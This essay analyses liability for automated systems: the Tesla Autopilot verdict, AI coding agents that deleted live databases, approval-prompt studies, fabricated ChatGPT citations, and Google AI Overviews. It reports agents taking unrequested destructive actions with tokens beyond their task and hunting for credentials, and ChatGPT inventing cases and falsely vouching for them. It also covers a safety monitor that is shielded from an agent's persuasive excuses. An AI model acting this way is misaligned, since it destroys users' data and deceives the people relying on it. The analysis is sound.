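This gap weakens the claim that Musk misled McGee, but it matters less under the consumer-expectations test, which does not depend on what McGee saw. Bloom excluded Musk's predictions about future self-driving cars but allowed statements about Autopilot in general, because those could help jurors decide what an ordinary consumer would have expected. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers went beyond this limit. It also pointed to Musk's caution that Autopilot did not account for traffic lights or stop signs. That caution matched what McGee already knew and would not have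 corrected his mistake about parked vehicles.

There was little evidence on how the name "Autopilot" affects drivers. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, blamed the crash on McGee's complacency and confusion about Autopilot, but conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

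Tesla could cite that result as evidence that few drivers are confused, while a safety regulator might be alarmed that one in 14 is. But the survey did not measure the belief that mattered in this case. McGee knew the car could not drive itself, so he would have been among the other 93 percent. A more useful survey would ask drivers whether Autopilot would brake for a vehicle parked beyond a junction. It would also describe the same system to some of them under another name, such as "Lane Assist".

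Other disputes over the marketing also depend on what people saw. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, buyers accuse Tesla of making deceptive promises about its "self-driving" cars. Tesla wants the court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that there is no proof they all saw the alleged misstatement on its website.

### What regulators found

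Federal agencies had been concerned about drivers' expectations for years. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. Tesla did not respond. Robert Sumwalt, who had written about the Asiana pilot's mistaken belief when he was a board member, later acknowledged as NTSB chair that highly automated systems can make operators complacent because they seem so reliable.

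The NTSB cannot order a recall, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can. According to Tesla, NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations. But NHTSA later investigated Autopilot and concluded that its controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". It described a mismatch between these weak controls and the confidence drivers were likely to place in a system that did so much of the driving. It found drivers who had acted late or not at all in the crashes it studied, across every version of Tesla's hardware.

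NHTSA also called the name "Autopilot" misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", and noted that other carmakers generally choose more conservative words such as "assist". This supports the plaintiffs' account of where expectations come from, but it is the agency's judgement, not a measure of how many drivers the name misled.

NHTSA looked at many crashes, so its findings are better evidence of a pattern than one trial is. However, a set of crashes cannot show how many drivers held the same beliefs and never crashed. Tesla objected that the investigation had nothing to do with McGee's crash and that the agency reached its conclusions five years later.

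Tesla responded to the investigation with a voluntary recall, but did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it had designed the system for. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, citing 20 crashes since the recall. Cummings testified that the recall's changes would "probably" have prevented McGee's crash, because the car would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot that day.

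### The verdict and the sum

When the three-week trial opened, Tesla said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (Fortune, 2025). The jury disagreed after deliberating for less than a day. It first valued the harm to each side and then applied the percentages of fault. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the totals before that reduction, and *Benavides v. Tesla* gives Tesla's share.

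| | Total damages | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 |
| Total | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 |

The judgment does not require Tesla to pay McGee's 67 percent share, which is $86.43 million. Benavides Leon's family settled confidentially with McGee in 2021, so the public does not know how much of that share he or his insurers paid.

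The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. This brought the total Tesla owed to $242.57 million. Punitive damages made up 82 percent of that total, so the division of fault had a fairly small direct effect on it. Each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla added $1.29 million.

Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Electrek writes that the decision "cost the company dearly", which is true only if most of the punitive damages are upheld. Without them, Tesla would owe less than $60 million, excluding interest and legal fees.

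### The judge's refusal and the appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. On a motion like this, a judge asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict on the evidence, so her refusal doesn't mean she would have divided the fault the same way.

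Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and its supporters filed briefs on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety feature, because the plaintiffs did not claim that every car needs geofencing or camera monitoring. They say that a carmaker could avoid such claims by offering no driver assistance at all, and that more people would then die.

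This is a serious concern if driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes. But a carmaker has other ways to reduce its liability. It can switch the system off on roads outside its intended use, or describe the system more modestly. A more modest description costs little except perhaps some sales.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages, which in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The foundation says Tesla followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risks and was not mainly at fault. It relies heavily on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom treated that case as different because it had not gone to trial. The foundation replies that the plaintiff in *Banner*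 sought punitive damages only after both sides had finished gathering evidence.

According to the foundation's brief, the plaintiffs argue that Autopilot induces drivers to be reckless. The foundation responds by citing cases in which courts refused to hold Apple and others liable for distracting drivers. The comparison seems weak because Autopilot, unlike a phone, steers the car, which gives the driver a much better reason to think that looking away is safe.

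The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, does not deny that McGee was at fault. *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial* reports that he calls it a case of "shared responsibility" in which Autopilot and Tesla's misrepresentations of what it could do played an integral part.

The two sides also disagree about the maximum punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom used the full $129 million as the baseline, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters use its own share of $42.57 million, which gives a cap of $127.71 million. They also argue that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than that share. Tesla's total bill could therefore end up at several levels, even if the finding of liability and the compensatory damages stand:

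| Outcome on appeal | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |

Both briefs support the lower baseline by citing *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.*, in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the defendant's half of $300,000 in damages. This is probably their best point, but the award in *Coates* was more than 50 times even the full $300,000, so the choice of baseline may not have decided that case.

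The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

### The trials Tesla won

Insurance Journal reported after the verdict that Tesla had won two earlier trials in California over Autopilot crashes and had settled several other cases confidentially. In the first trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victim in *Benavides* was a third party for the first time.

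That difference may have mattered a great deal. When a driver or a driver's family sues, jurors who blame the driver may see little reason to award damages. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, had not bought the car, accepted its warnings or chosen to rely on it, so jurors could hold McGee mainly responsible and still want Tesla to pay damages.

But Tesla's one loss and two wins are too few to show what decided any of these cases. The cases also differed in evidence, lawyers and state law, and Tesla may have settled the ones it most expected to lose.

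How far the driver pressed the accelerator also matters. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas "overrode" Autopilot before hitting a house and killing a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That driver had pressed the pedal all the way down. McGee's pedal was no more than a fifth of the way down and his car was still steering itself, so it is easier to believe that he thought Autopilot was still helping him.

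### Expectations as a cause of the crash

The jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault, but that figure does not show how much weight jurors gave to McGee's beliefs. They could have blamed Tesla for allowing Autopilot on that road, for checking his hands and not his eyes, for the lack of braking, or for poor warnings. The first two reasons would apply even if McGee had understood Autopilot correctly. A driver who knew exactly what it could do might still have looked down for too long because the car kept steering.

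The jurors also heard evidence unrelated to expectations. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding data recorded by the car. Tesla quoted Cummings as telling the press that the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a "cover up". In its August 2025 motion, Tesla insisted that the court had found no cover-up. Two months later, according to Electrek, the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it did not have certain crash data, but an outside researcher recovered it. If jurors were angry about the missing data, the $200 million in punitive damages may be weak evidence of what they thought of the marketing.

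The verdict shows that a jury can hear a driver admit full responsibility and still find the provider partly at fault. The jury assigned McGee the larger share of the fault, which is consistent with the experiments in which people blamed a driver more than a car when both had made mistakes. Tesla told the court that his share should have been "much closer to 100%", and another jury might have agreed.

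Whether McGee's expectations helped cause the crash depends on what he would have done in an ordinary car. Cummings believed he felt free to reach for his phone because he expected the car to handle the driving, but McGee did not say this. She admitted she could not know whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. Moore conceded that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign and crash. The two sides disputed whether people use their phones more often when Autopilot is on. Data from many drivers could answer that question much better than testimony about McGee.

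## Two disputes over AI coding agents that deleted live systems

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a small company's live database in nine seconds by running a command nobody had asked for. Four months earlier, another agent was involved in an outage at Amazon. Both incidents led to public arguments over whether the user or the tool was at fault.

### What a coding agent can do

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands on a computer. The user describes a task, and the model writes a command, reads the result and repeats this until the task is done. The agent usually works through the user's account, so it can change or delete whatever that account can.

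Many tasks also involve other companies' computers. To use them, a program sends an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The receiving service checks what the token allows but not who is using it. An agent that finds a token in a file can therefore use it for everything it permits, even if a person created it for one small job.

The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which displays a command and waits for the user to allow or reject it before the agent runs it. Users can usually turn these prompts off for some or all commands. Developers also test changes in a staging environment, a copy of their system kept separate from the live system that customers use, which is called production.

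### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses and sells a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

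Amazon replied that the interruption was the result of "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem had affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The two accounts agree on more than the tone of the argument suggests:

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's part | Engineers let it make the changes | It was involved, but by coincidence |
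| Access | Kiro had its operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Afterwards | AWS made peer review mandatory for production access | The same |
| Another AWS outage involving AI | Yes | No |

A spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. Amazon's published reply did not address the claim that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

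The main disagreement is over whether the broad permissions or Kiro's choice of fix caused the outage. If the Financial Times' sources are right, both were necessary: the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so instead of making a less drastic fix. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. That is true of the access problem, but it doesn't account for how likely each is to misuse the access. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but most engineers would probably hesitate to rebuild a live system to change it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement gave no figures.

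"User error" is also a vague description of a misconfigured role, because someone other than the engineer may have set the overly broad permissions. Since Amazon was the provider, the deployer and the employer, the phrase moved the fault from a product it sells to its own staff and settings.

The peer review fits either account, since a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, but it suggests that Amazon no longer considered one engineer's approval enough. The Decoder sees some tension between the review and Amazon's explanation. A senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

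In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of them involved an AI tool. It again called this user error, saying an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. However, Nolan (2026) writes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that an internal document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss them.

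### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, used a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the company's data with a hosting company called Railway. (SpaceX has since bought Cursor, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the product is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

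Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence for Friday 24 April 2026:

1. During a routine task in staging, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so, it looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
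4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

Crane, the agent and Railway each seem to have relied on an assumption that turned out to be wrong:

| | Assumption | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | The token could only manage domains | It gave access to everything in the account |
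| Crane | The backups would survive if the data was lost | Deleting the volume removed them too |
| The agent, by its own later account | The deletion would affect only staging | The volume held live data |
| Railway | Whoever sent a deletion command knew why | An agent sent it while fixing something else |

The next morning, customers of the rental firms arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

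### The founder's case and the replies

Crane blamed both companies that supplied his tools. Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment, and Crane had also written safety rules into his project. He argues that such rules are only advice to the model and that software has to enforce them. The wording of one rule supports him. As the agent later quoted it, the rule forbade destructive "git commands" (git is a program that tracks versions of code), which do not include deleting a Railway volume. A human engineer would have understood the rule's purpose, but a rule that depends on sensible interpretation gives weak protection against an agent that interprets badly.

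He complained that Railway deleted live data on a single command, stored backups with the data they were meant to protect, and issued tokens that were far too powerful. The day before the deletion, Railway was also promoting a service that connects AI agents to its platform.

Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab had shown delayed deletion as the default, so a customer who knew the website or had read that post could reasonably have expected time to undo a deletion. Crane does not say that he relied on either.

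The company's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was less apologetic. He blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Leib also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no reply from either.

Crane says that every Railway token can do everything, but Railway's Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment, and admits that the setup page "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane could have had a narrower token, as Railway says, but it might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to live services, he would have needed a token for the production environment. The agent could still have used that token to delete the production volume, unless Railway could also limit it to managing domains.

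### The case against the founder

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X thought Crane was at least as much to blame. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply says that other customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production.

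"Decision" seems too strong if Crane's account is accurate. He had the agent working in staging, and it reached production with a token he believed could only change domains. But he left the token where the agent could read it, and a careful engineer assumes any token might leak.

The age of his backup is harder to excuse. Rental firms depended on this data every day, and a recent copy kept with another company would have limited the damage whatever the cause. Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", although Crane says the warning was buried. That resembles the inconspicuous warning in the smoke detector pamphlet in *Carruth v. Pittway Corporation*, but a software company choosing where to keep its only recent backup should probably read more closely than someone fitting a smoke detector.

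PocketOS eventually got its data back. Reports differ on this mainly because they describe different moments. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the last three months of data as permanently lost, which matches Crane's first post. Computing reports that recovery took two days, while Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Both can be true, since the 30 minutes began only when Cooper stepped in. Railway had kept separate disaster backups that Crane could not see, so he was also wrong to think that everything recent was gone, though he had no way of knowing that on Saturday morning.

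### The agent's account of its error

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this a confession, and many news reports repeated it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar message that Claude Opus 5 wrote in July 2026 after mistaking a live database for a test one.

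These messages are weak evidence of why an agent acted. A language model answers "why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. Here the conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a question implying that something had gone wrong. The model might have written much the same apology whatever had led it to run the command.

Some of the agent's account can be checked against a log, which would show whether it opened Railway's documentation before the deletion and whether anyone had asked it to delete something. The guess about staging is harder to confirm. Any reasoning the model wrote before it acted would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Engineers could rerun the task many times, clearly labelling the volume "production" in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the labelled volumes as often as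 the others, a mistake about staging would be a poor explanation.

For a related reason, Anthropic is wary of agents' explanations. Its Claude Code agent has an "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether to block each risky command. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's comments, because the agent could write persuasive excuses for a dangerous action.

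### How often people approve an agent's requests

Amazon defended itself partly by pointing out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. These requests offer protection only to the extent that people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

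The 97 percent figure does not by itself show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which resembles the complacency found in laboratory monitoring tasks.

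Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. These are a company's figures in support of its own product, and the testers were not working on projects they cared about, so they may have read less carefully than someone protecting their own database would. Still, the gap is large enough that the prompts probably protect people much less than their designers intended.

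Independent studies also find shallow review of agents' work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices did this more often than others, so knowing the risks does not seem to be enough to ensure close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

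People who read a prompt can still miss what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information. Prompts usually show a command but not its effects. The command that deleted PocketOS's data contained the word "volumeDelete" and an identification code beginning "3d2c42fb". A reader could have seen that it would delete something, but not that the volume was live. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another case, from September 2026, in which the agent mishandled links from one folder to another. A prompt showing only the command would probably not have shown where those links led.

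People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people will read one meaningful request more carefully than 50 routine ones.

### What the terms of service say

Providers' contracts place most of the risk on the user. Cursor's *Terms of Service* make users responsible for evaluating the agent's output and for "bearing all risks" of using it. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates that warning to June 2025. Under a separate clause, anyone who enables the feature that runs code without confirmation accepts all the risks, expressly including data loss, and is "solely responsible" for safeguards and monitoring. A version of the terms took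 effect on 13 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, three months before PocketOS lost its data.

The terms also cap Cursor's liability at the customer's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. A customer paying $40 a month could recover at most $240. The terms exclude lost profits, which would probably be most of the loss for a company like PocketOS.

The clause on automatic execution applies only to people who have turned that feature on. Crane does not say in his post whether he had, which may be the most important missing fact in the dispute. If he had, he had agreed in writing to take the risk of this kind of loss. If he had not, Cursor should have displayed an approval prompt, so either someone approved the command or the safeguard failed. A failed safeguard would make his case against Cursor much stronger.

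Similarly, the *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, another maker of coding agents, hold the customer responsible for all uses of the service that result "directly or indirectly" from the customer's access. The hosting company Vercel has also changed its terms. Its *Updates to legal terms* describe changes meant to clarify "shared responsibility" when an AI system, including one from another company, acts on a customer's account.

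Courts do not enforce every clause of this kind, and a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. The rental firms had no agreement with Cursor, so its cap would not necessarily limit their claims. But their losses were purely economic, which would make a negligence claim harder.

### Reasonable care when an agent acts in seconds

The deletion took nine seconds, so the volume would have been gone before Crane could have understood the command. Watching an agent is a poor safeguard against damage that fast. An operator therefore has to take most precautions before the agent starts, by deciding what it can reach and what can be undone.

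In an invented example, a company's agent runs 20,000 commands a year, one of which would destroy data worth $100,000. Reading each prompt for five seconds takes about 28 hours a year, or $1,700 at $60 an hour. If the company's engineers catch dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, reading the prompts prevents $13,600 of expected loss, so it is worth the cost. But replacing a broad token with a narrow one might take ten minutes and remove 90 percent of the risk. Reading every prompt would then prevent only $1,360 of loss, less than it costs. A careful engineer would narrow the token first and might then reasonably save close attention for the few commands that cannot be undone.

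Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose course website Claude Code deleted, judged himself by a similar standard. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the agent unable to tell the live system from duplicates. He restored his data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. Grigorev mostly blamed his own setup, while Crane mostly blamed his suppliers for a similar loss.

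An operator can take these precautions only if the provider makes the limits clear. Crane could not have guarded against a power he did not know the token had. Railway knew about that power and could add an undo period for every customer at once. It did so within days, which suggests that the change was not very difficult. If a court were willing to treat Railway's service as a product, an easy fix for a foreseeable danger would be strong evidence of a defective design under the risk-utility test.

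Anthropic, the model's maker, could also have foreseen the danger. Its article on building auto mode describes an earlier incident in which an agent met a login error and began searching files for other tokens. The article also lists agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one, and says that Anthropic had documented this overeager behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, the model Crane was using. Customers who choose a model for its reputation have probably not read that documentation, so the companies that build products on the model are better placed to act on it.

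Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production. This is sensible, since Anthropic's automatic check missed 17 percent of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 real cases. But the testers missed 86 percent, so a provider that relies on human review should expect it to fail often. The review is more likely to work if the prompt reads "this will permanently delete the live database and its backups" and appears only when that is true.

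## Rulings, laws and proposals on who must check

Providers of coding agents tell users to check what the agent does. Courts have likewise faulted lawyers for filing a chatbot's work unchecked, but in 2026 a German court rejected Google's defense that users can check.

### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a response citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had researched and written the response, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it.

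Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, but the dispute depended on federal law, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He told the court he had used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. A search engine can miss a case or return an irrelevant one, but it does not invent cases. When Schwartz couldn't find the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. His poor database made this slightly more plausible. But the citation gave a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, which contains published decisions, and he knew of free websites where he could look up such citations.

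He also asked ChatGPT to show him the *Varghese* opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes his request and the reply, which began "Certainly!" ChatGPT also told him that the cases "indeed exist" and were in the main legal databases, according to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. This was hardly a check, because ChatGPT had invented the cases.

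LoDuca relied on a person in much the same way. He read the document for style but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that there is nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The penalty depended heavily on what the lawyers did after filing. They did not withdraw the document when the airline reported that it could not find the cases it cited. To gain time, LoDuca falsely told the court he was on vacation, and they then submitted excerpts of the fake decisions. Castel found bad faith in these acts, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly.

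Later courts have been stricter about the mistake itself. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. Unlike Schwartz, who had expected ChatGPT to work as a search engine, this lawyer had written the drafts himself and used it as an editor to improve the prose. He said he had not known that such tools often invent legal sources. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. It also refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

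In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, because she thought fines were not deterring others. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two put their names to the filings without checking what he had added.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's online shop together with "scam", a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary written by its AI system. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

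The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. Three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German courts treat a search engine that lists links as an indirect contributor to any harm, so it has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) instead treats Google's AI overviews as the company's own statements, because they summarised the results in new words and made claims found in none of the linked pages. The court added that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone. It also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody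 to sue, since the linked websites had not made the false claims.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it removed liability. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. In German press law, a publisher can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside would correct it, because many people read only the headline. An overview likewise gives a complete answer, and the ones in this case carried no sign that they might be unreliable. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. That point applies to many other tools, because a provider that sells its product as a way to save time can't easily assume that customers will spend that time checking.

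After the ruling, Google said that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). This is a weak answer here because none of the linked pages mentioned the connection between the companies.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The German text, LG München I (2026), states that this type of claim does not depend on fault, a clause missing from the English translation. The court therefore ordered Google to stop without finding it careless or awarding damages. It left open whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that two of the publishers' claims failed, including one about a statement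 that readers might infer but neither overview made. The order is preliminary, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google said in June that it would appeal.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees German courts converging on this view. A Hamburg court has applied similar rules to a claim that a chatbot made up, and a case from Hamm is going to the Federal Court of Justice. But it is too early to call this settled. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for an overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that a Berlin court took a different approach from the Munich court's in LG Berlin II (2026), a dispute over AI answers that listed imitations of brand-name perfumes.

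### Why the courts gave different answers

Searchers in the Munich case could have checked the overview but lost little by believing it, while the publisher lost reputation and possibly customers. The publisher had not used the tool or agreed to any terms, and it could not make searchers follow the links. In *Mata*, the lawyers had a professional duty to check and had signed the document, and the court and the airline relied on them to have checked it.

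In a third case, the person who could have checked was also the one who lost money. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) recounts that the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The airline lost because it was as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website.

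| | *Mata* | Munich | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who presented the AI's text | The lawyers | Google | The airline |
| Who relied on it | The court and the opponent | People searching | The customer |
| Who could be harmed | The court, the opponent and the client | The publishers | The customer |
| Who had to answer for it | The lawyers | Google | The airline |

In all three rulings, whoever presented the AI's text to others was held responsible for it, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. Google was the AI's provider and the lawyers were its operators, but that difference did not decide the cases.

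None of the three decided what a provider owes to an operator who relies on its tool. OpenAI was not a party to *Mata*, so the lawyers' punishment doesn't show that OpenAI had done enough to explain what ChatGPT was. A client who lost a case because of invented citations could sue the lawyer, and the lawyer could then try to recover any damages from the provider, which would test the provider's responsibility much more directly.

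### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out in advance how the work of checking is divided for systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for screening job applicants and assessing people's credit.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and foreseeable misuse that could cause harm |
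| 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, monitoring, and human oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

Article 14 describes automation bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, and requires the provider to enable people to stay aware of it. This protection is fairly weak, since the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Hiding the system's answer until the operator has given their own would probably protect better than a training slide about bias, and the article is broad enough to allow either.

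Article 13 addresses scope gaps more directly. If it applied to stroke software, instructions that referred only to a "large vessel occlusion" would probably be inadequate, because they would not specify which vessels the software covers. But these instructions go to the deployer, which here is the hospital. A doctor on night duty would learn about the limit only if the hospital included it in training or the provider displayed it on the screen.

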